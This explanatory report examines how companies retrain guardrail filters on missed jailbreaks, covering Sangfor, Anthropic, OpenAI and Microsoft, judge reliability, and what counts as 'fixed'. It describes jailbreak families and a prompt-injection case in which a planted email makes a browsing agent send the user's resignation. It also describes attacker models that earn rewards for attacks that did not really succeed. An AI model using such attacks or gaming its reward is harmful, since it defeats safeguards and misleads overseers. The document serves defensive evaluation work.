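Evidence on what share of attacks a deployed guardrail catches has to come from the companies that run one, because no theorem gives that rate. Sangfor has published the fullest record of a pipeline that retrains a filter on the attacks it missed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each described parts of a similar pipeline.

### How Sangfor builds an update

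Sangfor's guardrail can miss a known type of harmful request when it appears in a new form, such as classical Chinese. It can also miss requests on harmful subjects that its training didn't cover, such as betting advice. Staff learn of new forms from customers, their own red-team exercises, research papers and security forums. They learn of missing subjects mainly from customers, for example when a bank notices that requests for betting advice are getting through.

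Software also looks for subjects that nobody has reported. Ming and colleagues convert each conversation x into a vector φ(x) and compute its average distance from the ten most similar training examples x′:

s(x) = (1/10) Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))].

The software keeps conversations that score above the 99th percentile of the training examples' scores and groups similar ones together. When a group reaches 30, staff decide whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what customers ask about, or noise. AdaptiveGuard also reacts to unfamiliar messages, but in Ming and colleagues' tests its detector missed two harmful subjects whose wording looks ordinary, so AdaptiveGuard never learned them. Sangfor's search is meant to find such subjects by their meaning, though an attack too rare to produce 30 similar conversations will not reach staff by this route.

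Once staff confirm a threat, three language models write about 4,000 examples, normally 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless ones in each of Chinese and English. If the threat is a new form of request, the software takes plain requests from a pool of more than 100,000 and rewrites them in that form. The harmful ones cover ten categories, so the filter is less likely to associate the form with one kind of harm. Between 20% and 30% of the harmless examples are deliberately borderline, but if the threat is a new subject, all of them are. For example, the harmless gambling data includes a question about how banks detect illegal payments, because a filter trained on unrelated harmless messages could do well just by blocking the whole subject.

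Other software checks each example's format and label, using instructions drawn from the staff's description of the threat, and sends faulty examples back for repair. The current guardrail then classifies every remaining example eight times. An example counts as hard if the guardrail gets it wrong even once or has an average confidence of 80% or less. The pipeline keeps all the hard examples. It also keeps some easy ones, up to half as many as the hard ones for the label that the guardrail already handles better and up to a quarter as many for the other label.

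These unequal shares correct a bias in the hard examples. In one test, the original guardrail caught 97% of harmful role-play requests but also blocked 67% of harmless ones, so most of the hard examples were harmless. A filter trained only on the hard examples had an F1 score of 89.4, which rose to 98.4 when the pipeline added easy ones. That rebalanced set had 2,235 examples, and training on the full batch of 4,000 gave almost the same score, 98.5. For gambling, the rebalanced set scored slightly higher than the full batch, 98.6 against 97.3.

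Each update trains a new classifier from the same starting model, using the examples kept from every round so far, so engineers can discard a bad update without losing earlier repairs. To pass the release gate, the classifier's F1 score must be at least 95 on the new threat and fall by no more than 5 on any earlier one. If the score on the new threat is below 90, the pipeline generates new examples. If it is at least 90 but the classifier still fails the gate, the classifier undergoes reinforcement learning on all the accumulated examples, with a larger penalty for missed attacks than for false alarms. After two failures, staff take over.

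### Six threats and six updates

Between April and June 2026, this pipeline closed 14 of 15 new threats, about twice the rate of the old manual process. An update took 16 hours, or 24 if it needed the extra stage. The one failure involved a language with little training data. Ming and colleagues attribute it to the models that write the examples. These models are weak in such languages, so similar attacks will probably defeat the pipeline again.

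They give detailed scores for six of the 15 threats:

| Threat, in order of update | F1 of the original guardrail | F1 just before the threat's own update | F1 just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
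| Mathematical obfuscation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

The two middle columns show spill-over, the protection against one threat that comes from updates aimed at others, which was small in every case. Mathematical obfuscation, which hides a request in symbols and equations, had the most time to benefit. The guardrail's score on it rose from 58 to 69 over five updates, two of which dealt with other jailbreak techniques, and then jumped to 97 after the update aimed at it. Of the 910 messages in that test, 413 are harmful, so a filter that blocked everything would score 62, slightly better than the guardrail did before those five updates and slightly worse than it did after them.

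Even this modest rise may overstate the spill-over. Ming and colleagues also reproduced 500 attacks from a published method that disguises requests as formal logic. This set contains no harmless messages, so every block is correct, and the catch rate can be calculated from the F1 score F (as a fraction) as F ÷ (2 − F). On this basis, the original guardrail caught 56% of the attacks, and the next five versions caught 64%, 55%, 60%, 59% and 63%. The catch rate did not improve steadily, and retraining from scratch evidently shifts it by several points each time.

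The update for mathematical obfuscation then raised the catch rate on the logic attacks to 86%. The pipeline had not trained on that set, so the update also worked on a related attack from another source. Qwen3Guard 8B, a larger ready-made guard, caught 84% of the same attacks without any update. It scored only 78 on Sangfor's own test for this threat, which suggests that much of the update's advantage is specific to Sangfor's traffic.

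The extra reinforcement learning stage may have made the guardrail fit known threats more closely at the expense of unknown ones. In the role-play update, the stage raised scores on all five threats in the training data but lowered the score on mathematical obfuscation, which the guardrail had not yet learned, from 73.2 to 68.7. However, this was a single training run, and in the only other update that used the stage, the score on a threat not yet learned rose by two points.

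Earlier repairs held up well, with the score for each threat never later falling more than 1.4 points below its level after the update for that threat. On six general safety benchmarks, the final version scored higher than the original on five and 0.2 points lower on the other. Training on the examples from every round seems to have prevented the regressions that repeated automatic updates could cause.

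Several authors work for Sangfor or did the research during an internship there, and Sangfor's staff chose the threats and supplied the test data. The tests excluded the examples that started each update but consisted largely of traffic that the guardrail had mishandled, so the scores do not describe its performance on ordinary traffic. No attacker adapted to each new version. The score of 97 on mathematical obfuscation comes from a fixed collection of attacks, as did the early results for most defences that adaptive attackers later broke. The pipeline covers only single requests and single exchanges, not attacks spread over a long conversation.

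### Three partial records

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft automate different steps, and only Anthropic's record mainly concerns separate filters:

| Company | Main automatic steps | What it retrains | What it has measured | What it has not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Writing training examples, including variants of reported attacks | Classifiers outside the main model | Successful attacks per attempt, and requests refused | Passages of its risk reports, withheld for public safety |
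| OpenAI | Searching for attacks with a trained attacker | The model that controls its browsing agent | No figures in its account of the loop | Success rates before and after an update |
| Microsoft | Some of the safety tests | The main model | Harmful answers before and after repair, for Phi-3 | Attack success rates from the Phi-4 red-team exercise |

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's filters concentrate on a few dangerous subjects, at first chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. People write a constitution, a plain-language list of what the filters should allow and block. A language model generates training examples from this list, and the company trains classifiers on them. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) had one classifier for inputs and another for outputs, and Anthropic reports that it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The system started from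 written rules, but people can revise those rules in response to attacks they find or add the attacks to later training data.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test of a faster way to turn a reported attack into a new classifier, using generated attack variants as in *Rapid Response*. Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from an earlier red-teaming exercise into two halves by date. After training on variants of the earlier half, the classifier let through 0.53% of attacks in the later half, down from 11%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it one to two hours, but Anthropic warned that deployment could add days.

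The people who wrote the later attacks were responding to the old classifier and probably reused techniques from the first half. The twentyfold fall therefore shows how quickly the company can catch up with a group of attackers, but not what they would have done next. The update also raised the false positive rate on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

Anthropic's plan depends on learning about new attacks soon after they appear. In a 2025 report, the company forecast, based on judgement, that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks (methods that work on most questions in a dangerous subject) would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. The report said that adjusting the classifiers could often fix a weakness within one to ten days, while more fundamental repairs might take weeks or months. The rapid-response section of Anthropic's February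 2026 risk report lists the considerations that determine the response but gives no times.

Outside attackers supply many of the findings. By February 2026 Anthropic was paying up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, compared with $26,000 the previous May, and more than 100 people a month were taking part. Participants attack a free copy of the model with eight biology questions, and Anthropic can train on their attempts. It generally runs a separate bounty before releasing significant changes. Participants can change their approach after each failure, so the bounty program is closer to an adaptive test than anything in Sangfor's record.

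### A new design and its bounty results

Further red teaming exposed a weakness that more training examples might not have fixed. The output classifier checked each answer without the question, so an answer that was harmful in context could look harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the input classifier with one that evaluates the answer together with the preceding conversation. To reduce computation, a lighter classifier was then added to check every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. In the final version, the lighter classifier is a simple one that uses the main model's internal signals.

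They counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attack methods that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives:

| System | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Per million attempts | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Classifier that reads whole exchanges | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
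| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Participants attacked the final version for an estimated 1,736 hours, and none found a method that got all eight questions answered in that much detail. This version needed about a fortieth of the computing power of the single classifier that reads whole exchanges.

The fall from 18.7 to 5.1 is uncertain evidence of improvement. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If findings were independent, a system no better than the old one would still yield one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and payments also changed between some of the bounties. The consistently lower rates of the three newer systems are better evidence than the final figure alone.

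Bounty participants can also miss attacks that other people find. No participant got the two-stage version to answer all eight questions in detail close to an unguarded model's. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Anthropic reports that government testers of an earlier system similarly built software that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one, which the company then used to improve its safeguards.

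Anthropic has since automated more of the search. In an update dated 19 October 2026, it describes an automated red-teaming system that it compared with its bounties from April to September, using the same eight questions and three generations of deployed biology classifiers.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month when the final system ran in shadow mode. At the bank's volume, that rate would mean 50 refusals a day. But most people never ask Claude about dangerous biology or chemistry, and the mistakes mainly affect people who work on related subjects. The 21.5% false positive rate on difficult biology questions came from an earlier classifier, but it shows that an average over all traffic can badly understate how often a biologist is wrongly flagged.

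### Tightening and loosening a filter

Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon found a technique that bypassed them and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. On 12 June the US government restricted foreign access to the model. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, it suspended the model for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July.

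That figure is for the attack that prompted the repair, so it is weak evidence about related attacks. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extremely strong, but the announcement doesn't include the results. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more. The repair probably had a modest benefit, because the company found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

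Loosening the biology filter took more human work. At launch, Fable 5 diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Over several weeks, people rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85% in the company's tests. The updated classifier still diverts professional research in areas such as virology and toxicology.

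The two cases concern different subjects, but the difference in effort makes sense. A reported attack gives the pipeline something definite to block, and software can produce thousands of variants of it. Loosening a filter requires someone to decide which borderline requests are acceptable, and a mistake could let a dangerous answer through. If a company automates only the updates that block attacks, its filters may therefore tighten faster than they loosen.

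Anthropic has also proposed a draft scale for deciding how urgently to respond to cybersecurity jailbreaks, which rates the severity of each from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. The company promises to start deploying preliminary measures for the most severe class as soon as it confirms the severity, but it has set no deadline for finishing a repair.

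### OpenAI's browsing agent

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes attacks on an agent that reads web pages and email and acts in the user's browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections against the agent. This attacker model can try a draft in a simulator, read a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the draft several times before submitting it. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive.

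OpenAI trains the agent's model on successful attacks. One round of this training produced an updated model that OpenAI released to all Atlas users. OpenAI also uses records of these attacks to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's prompt and other safeguards outside the model. This part of the loop is the closest to generated filters, but the account omits how a finding becomes a change to those safeguards and how much of the work people do.

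OpenAI's attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which helps it find weaknesses that outsiders would need more tries to discover. It found attacks that neither the company's human red team nor outside reports had produced, including some that took hundreds of steps. But the post doesn't report how often attacks on the agent succeeded before or after the update, or how many harmless tasks the new model refuses or abandons. Such figures matter because, in the Gemini study, one attack program remained highly effective after training that had defeated most replayed attacks. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

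### Microsoft's break-fix cycles

Microsoft developed Phi-3, a family of small language models, using repeated rounds of attack and repair that *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) calls a "break-fix" cycle. In each round, developers assemble safety examples, train the model on them and run automated and manual tests. They then give the most promising versions to a separate red team, and use its findings and the test results to choose the next examples. The developers found that several rounds dealt with many more risks than a single round of training usually can.

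This cycle is much less automatic than Sangfor's. A person has to interpret the red team's findings before they become training data, and the repair changes the main model instead of a filter, so the cycle is mainly evidence for the general idea of repeated repair. *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) shows a significant fall in harmful answers after this training. The developers caution that the percentages are inflated because the red team deliberately tried to draw out harmful answers over several turns. The percentages are useful for comparing the model before and after repair, but they do not estimate how often ordinary users would see a harmful answer.

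*Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the same red team spent two weeks testing Phi-4 by imitating both ordinary and hostile users. The team found several risky behaviours, which the developers addressed with more safety training. It also tried attack text that software had optimised against a Phi-3 model, and the text did not work on Phi-4. A new search against Phi-4 itself might have found text that worked. The developers say that more red teaming is needed across a wider range of situations.

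### What companies can and cannot count

Companies can measure the speed of a repair directly because their own systems record when each step starts and ends. They can also count the staff hours a repair takes and the known threats that pass the release gate. Sangfor's figures on these points are therefore credible, even though nobody outside the company has checked them. The bank can use these figures to judge whether repairing its filter every week would be practical.

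Such a record leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. If Sangfor missed 30 other threats in the same two months, its count would still be 14 out of 15. Anthropic planned to look for missed jailbreaks by running slower, more powerful classifiers on past conversations, but by February 2026 it had made this a lower priority because the results had not been useful enough to act on. The company still has its bounties and pays outside firms to search for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets, but a careful attacker would avoid both.

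A gap in coverage can be just as hard to see. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). A filter that isn't running blocks nothing and raises no false alarms, so its log can look the same as that of a filter with no attacks to stop.

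Comparing two separate searches can give a rough estimate of how many attack methods both missed. Suppose the bank's red team finds 20 working methods and bounty participants find 15, with 10 on both lists. The participants found half of the red team's methods. If the searches are independent, the participants presumably found half of all methods, which puts the total at 30. The two lists contain 25 different methods, so about five remain unknown. The true number of unknown methods is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the easy methods first, which makes their lists overlap more than independent ones would. Anthropic has compared its automated attacker with its bounties, and a similar estimate could be made if it published the overlap.

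It is also hard to know what would have happened without a repair. If attacks in verse disappear from the bank's log a week after an update, the filter may have discouraged the attackers, or they may have switched techniques, lost interest for unrelated reasons, or found a kind of verse the filter does not recognise. Comparing customers who have the update with those still waiting for it would help, but attackers can move between the groups.

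The bank could make a better comparison by keeping the old filter running in shadow mode after the new one takes over. Both filters would then process the same traffic, and staff could review a sample of the messages that only one of them flagged. This would show how many attacks the update stopped that the old version would have let through, and how many harmless messages it newly blocked. It would not reveal attacks that both versions miss. It also would not show whether the main model would have refused the blocked requests anyway. To learn that, the bank would have to run those requests through an isolated copy of its chatbot and check the answers.

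## Whether automatic fixes create false confidence

A company can count its repairs but not the attacks that nobody noticed, so its staff may judge its safety by how many findings they have marked as fixed. Once the bank releases its verse filter, its dashboard may list the system prompt leak as fixed. A manager could easily take this to mean that the chatbot no longer leaks its prompt, although the tests may have shown only that the recorded attacks no longer work. "Fixed" can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence:

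| Possible meaning of "fixed" | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The recorded attacks no longer work | Replays of those attacks |
| Other attacks in the same family no longer work | Held-out attacks from that family |
| No practical attack achieves the same goal | New attempts by people or software that can adapt to the filter |
| The model no longer has the weakness | Attacks on the model with the filter switched off |

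A generated filter cannot make the last meaning true, because it leaves the main model unchanged. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) proposes a rule for ordinary software that would suit this case. A flaw counts as remediated only if the released product no longer contains it, and a company that has only made the flaw harder to exploit should report it separately as mitigated. By this rule, the bank has mitigated its leak but not remediated it.

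Even with newer software repair tools, a patch that stops a known exploit can differ in effect from the developers' repair. *CodeMechanic* (2026) describes a manual check of 51 generated patches that had all stopped a known exploit when it was replayed. Only 17 were equivalent to the developers' repair.

Misreading "fixed" does harm when it changes what people do. Suppose the filter stops 90% of successful attacks, and the bank feels safe enough to give the chatbot access to payments. If each remaining successful attack now costs customers more than ten times as much as before, they lose more in total than they did without the filter.

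### The case for fixing automatically

Slow repair also does harm, because attackers can keep using a weakness the company already knows about. Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations handled software flaws that a US government list identifies as under active attack. CyberScoop reported that the organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. Sistany adds that teams still closed the cases they reached in a median of nine days, but the number of cases had grown by 78%.

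These figures concern the installation of software patches, but a guardrail team with too many findings would face the same problem. If the verse attack succeeds 20 times a day, it will succeed 860 times during a 43-day wait. A filter that takes effect after one day and stops only half of the later attacks would cut this to 440. The bank should therefore use the filter without calling the leak fixed.

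Automation could also free experts to look for new attacks. Srivastava and colleagues say that it augments human expertise, but they don't measure this. Sangfor's estimates imply that automation saves at least 38 hours of staff time per threat. Managers could have experts spend those hours looking for new attacks, or they could cut the team.

A high share of fixed findings may create false confidence, because the findings left open may be the most serious. Sistany argues that companies first fix the flaws that are cheap to fix, so the remaining ones tend to involve a product's basic design and are often valuable to attackers. A guardrail pipeline may similarly close every finding that a text pattern can catch and leave open those that need a change to the agent's permissions.

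### Findings that were never failures

Some red-team findings are not real failures. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* describes how a team at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia trained a language model to attack guardrails. The attacker earned a reward when a judge model, Opus 4.8, classified the target's response as a violation of a particular policy. Manual checks of early tests showed that rewarded attacks could outnumber real violations. An attack can appear to succeed because the guardrail is offline, a filter lets messages through after an error, or the judge misclassifies a refusal as a success.

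The judge also rewarded attacks that caused a different failure from the one intended. The researchers picked out 274 rewarded attacks where the judge's explanations suggested this mistake. One of them reviewed all 274 and found that none had achieved its intended goal. The review shows that a capable judge can make this mistake hundreds of times, but not how common the mistake is, because the researchers chose suspicious cases. No second person checked the review.

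In another task, the attacker had to get a specific piece of personal data past a detector. An attacker can appear to win by leaving the data out, since the detector then has nothing to find. The team's system now rewards the attacker only if the data is present, but checking this isn't trivial. An earlier language-model checker marked the data as present in 13.5% of the cases where it was missing.

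When a red-team finding is false, the pipeline may still record a successful repair, because an attack that never worked will also fail after the pipeline adds a filter. If 100 of the bank's 300 findings are false, the dashboard could show 300 fixes when there were only 200 failures to fix.

A test from software repair would catch many of these cases. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), each exploit had to work on the original program, stop working after the patch, and work again after the researchers removed the patch. All 23 generated patches passed, but the paper cautions that this small sample does not show whether such patches are correct in general. The bank could run the same test with its filter on, off and on again, repeating each attack several times because the chatbot's answers vary.

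### Judges that make the same mistakes

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 answers:

| Judge | Harmful answers caught | "Harmful" verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.4% | 94.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5.9% | 88.9% |

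The classifier, trained for this job, made attacks look more successful than they were. The other three, small general-purpose chat models, missed many harmful answers, which would make almost any filter look good. Gao did not tune the chat models' instructions, and larger models may do better.

Gao recommends multiplying the reported attack success rate by the share of "harmful" verdicts that are correct, which removes false successes. To add back the successes the judge missed, the bank would also have to divide by the share of harmful answers the judge catches. If the 7B judge made mistakes at the same rates on the bank's answers, a reported success rate of 2% would become 2% × 0.940 ÷ 0.174, or about 11%.

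The choice of judge can reverse which model appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

Adding more judges may not help, because they tend to fail on the same answers. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected 6,642 answers to attacks that one judge had flagged as harmful. People considered only 1,437 of them harmful. On a balanced selection of these answers, four other judges did little better than chance. These answers were probably unusually hard to judge, since one judge had already flagged them all. But when the other three judges were all wrong, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%. It would have stayed near 54% if their mistakes had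 been independent.

The models that write attacks and filters may share blind spots too. If both models miss the possibility of putting a request in a crossword, the red team won't try it, the filter won't cover it, and the release gate won't test it. The evidence for this is indirect. For instance, Dingeto and Leeney's filter caught fewer attacks when models from other companies wrote them. The bank could reduce the risk by having people or another supplier write the final test.

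### How people treat automated results

No study appears to have directly examined how security teams behave after software fixes a finding for them. The closest evidence comes from research on automation in general and on programmers who use AI.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments with people who supervised automated systems or took advice from them. Both expert and novice supervisors became complacent when other tasks competed for their attention, and practice alone did not prevent it. People who received imperfect automated advice made errors of both omission and commission, and training did not prevent them. An analyst at the bank would make an error of omission by missing a leak because the dashboard did not show it, and an error of commission by approving a generated rule that blocks questions about card activation.

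More recent research on AI has found similar effects, including in medical diagnosis. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of these effects seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. A company can change at least the interface and the accountability.

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional programmers and studied how they worked with an AI assistant. None of the programmers they observed asked for secure code in their first prompt, even if they had just described the relevant risk in the interview. They trusted routine and security-critical code about equally, and thought about security mainly when reviewing the assistant's code, often under time pressure. The study is small and had no comparison group working without AI.

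*Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) explains that experiments on AI and secure programming have given mixed results. In one with 47 participants, those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated it as more secure. Another, with 58 participants, found only marginal differences, and a third, with 25, found that AI improved security on the harder of two problems.

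Biolo and colleagues are planning an experiment on repair that will use hidden tests to detect "fake fixes", which pass the visible tests but leave the flaw in place. In a pilot with eight doctoral students, two of the 16 manual repairs were fake fixes, while none of the 16 made with AI were. The researchers had expected the opposite, but the sample is far too small to be conclusive. Participants said they trusted the assistant's output with little checking. Complacency is therefore a well-supported concern, but nobody knows how large the effect is in teams that use generated guardrails.

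### The charge of security theatre

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that red teaming in general can create false confidence. They examined six red-teaming exercises, most of them by AI companies. All six found problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Companies often gave few details of their fixes and had no standard way to report how much the fixes had helped, so outsiders often couldn't tell whether a risk was under control. Feffer and colleagues conclude that treating red teaming as a remedy for every risk comes close to security theatre, which reassures people without making them much safer.

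In every case in the study, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, which partly counters the study's own criticism. The study also relied on what companies had disclosed, and they may have done more in private. Releasing a model after finding a problem is reasonable if the repair works, but outsiders had no way to check whether it did, which is the more serious complaint.

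Findings can also have larger consequences than they did in those six cases. For example, the bypass of Claude Fable 5's safeguards led to the model's suspension, though only because of a government restriction. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team acknowledges the scepticism and argues for imitating real attacks on complete products instead of only testing models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that red teaming is a necessary but small part of the solution and that its current focus on technical flaws is too narrow.

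An automatic pipeline addresses one of these criticisms, because it links each finding to a specific change and a test that outsiders could inspect, but it may worsen another problem. Feffer and colleagues found that people with limited time kept returning to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get. Training an attacker model on rewards creates a similar incentive, and the Commonwealth Bank team warns that one successful tactic can crowd out others. A pipeline could close hundreds of easy findings without trying a difficult attack.

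### What 300 blocked attacks show

Suppose the bank tests its new filter on 300 held-out attacks in verse, and none succeeds. If each attack succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. The largest p for which that chance is at least 5% is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%.

The bank can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 1% of attacks from the same source would succeed. Even a 1% rate would leave the bank exposed to attackers who can try many times.

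The limit is higher if the attacks are not independent. Suppose all attacks in one verse form, such as the limerick, succeed or fail together. The number of forms then matters more than the number of attacks:

| The 300 attacks | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 300 independent attacks | 1.0% |
| 30 verse forms, 10 attacks in each | 9.5% |
| 10 verse forms, 30 attacks in each | 25.9% |
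| One verse form, 300 attacks | 95.0% |

These limits also hold only if the judge detects every successful attack. If it detected only 17.4% of harmful answers, the 1.0% limit would rise to about 5.7% (1.0% ÷ 0.174). The calculation would also be invalid if the bank had already used the same 300 attacks to choose between filters.

None of the limits applies to new attack families, because the test included no attacks from them. If a fifth of next month's attacks came from new families, the overall success rate could be as high as about 21% and still be consistent with the test, even if the test had used 300 independent attacks. Testing 3,000 attacks in verse would lower that maximum only to about 20%, whereas testing even a few dozen attacks from other families could reveal a serious gap.

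### Who should approve a fix

One safeguard is to have a person approve every fix, as Uber does for its generated policies, but approval can become a formality when there are many fixes. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) describes human approval as a common security measure for AI agents that experts don't always recommend, at a time when companies expect to deploy agents by the thousands.

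*Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) warns that letting software handle more cases when operators are busy can train them to approve its decisions without checking. It proposes regularly sending a sample of cases for compulsory human review. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that people rely less on an AI's advice if they make their own decision before seeing it, so the bank's reviewer could read the attack, write down what the filter should block, and only then look at the generated rule. Having the AI explain its advice is a less certain remedy, because an explanation can increase over-reliance unless it makes the advice easy to check.

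The bank could decide in advance to require approval only for changes that are hard to reverse or could do serious harm. A narrow rule against an attack in progress might take effect at once and expire after two days unless someone approves it. A person should approve any retrained classifier or loosened filter before release, as well as any decision to give the chatbot new powers because of a fix. To test whether reviewers are checking the changes, the bank could put deliberately faulty rules in their queue and count how many they reject.

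### An honest release report

AISI's principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse set out five steps for developers: stating what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they are considering, describing the safeguards, documenting the evidence that they work, planning regular reassessments, and deciding whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. AISI also sees value in letting outside parties criticise the developers' justification and in publishing a version of it, without sensitive details if necessary. Feffer and colleagues would also have developers state who is responsible for each repair and how it will be evaluated.

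Sistany recommends publishing the share of findings fixed together with the scope of the search. Otherwise, a company could improve its figure simply by looking for fewer flaws. For the verse filter, the bank's report might contain these entries, with invented figures:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The filter blocks requests in verse for the system prompt. The model still leaks the prompt when the filter is off. |
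| Assumed attacker | A verified customer who sees only refusals and has five tries |
| Scope of the search | Typed messages in English and Spanish, but no uploaded documents |
| Findings | 24 reported, 20 confirmed by a person |
| Held-out attacks in verse | None of 300 succeeded. The filter blocked 291 and the model refused nine. |
| Attacks from new families | 18 of 60 succeeded |
| Adaptive attack | Two outside testers got past the filter after three hours |
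| Judge | Caught 92 of 100 harmful answers labelled by people |
| Harmless messages | 12 of 10,000 newly blocked |
| Old attacks | Two of 500 work again |
| Approval and expiry | A named engineer approved the release. New tests are due in 30 days, or sooner if the main model changes. |

The entry for held-out attacks counts those stopped by the filter separately from those stopped by the model, because another layer can hide a weak filter, as the judge did in the Self-Improving Safety Framework. The two old attacks that work again are negative flips. A public version could leave out which new attack families succeeded, but managers need to know how many attacks did. If 18 of 60 attacks from new families still get through, the bank has good reason not to give the chatbot access to payments.
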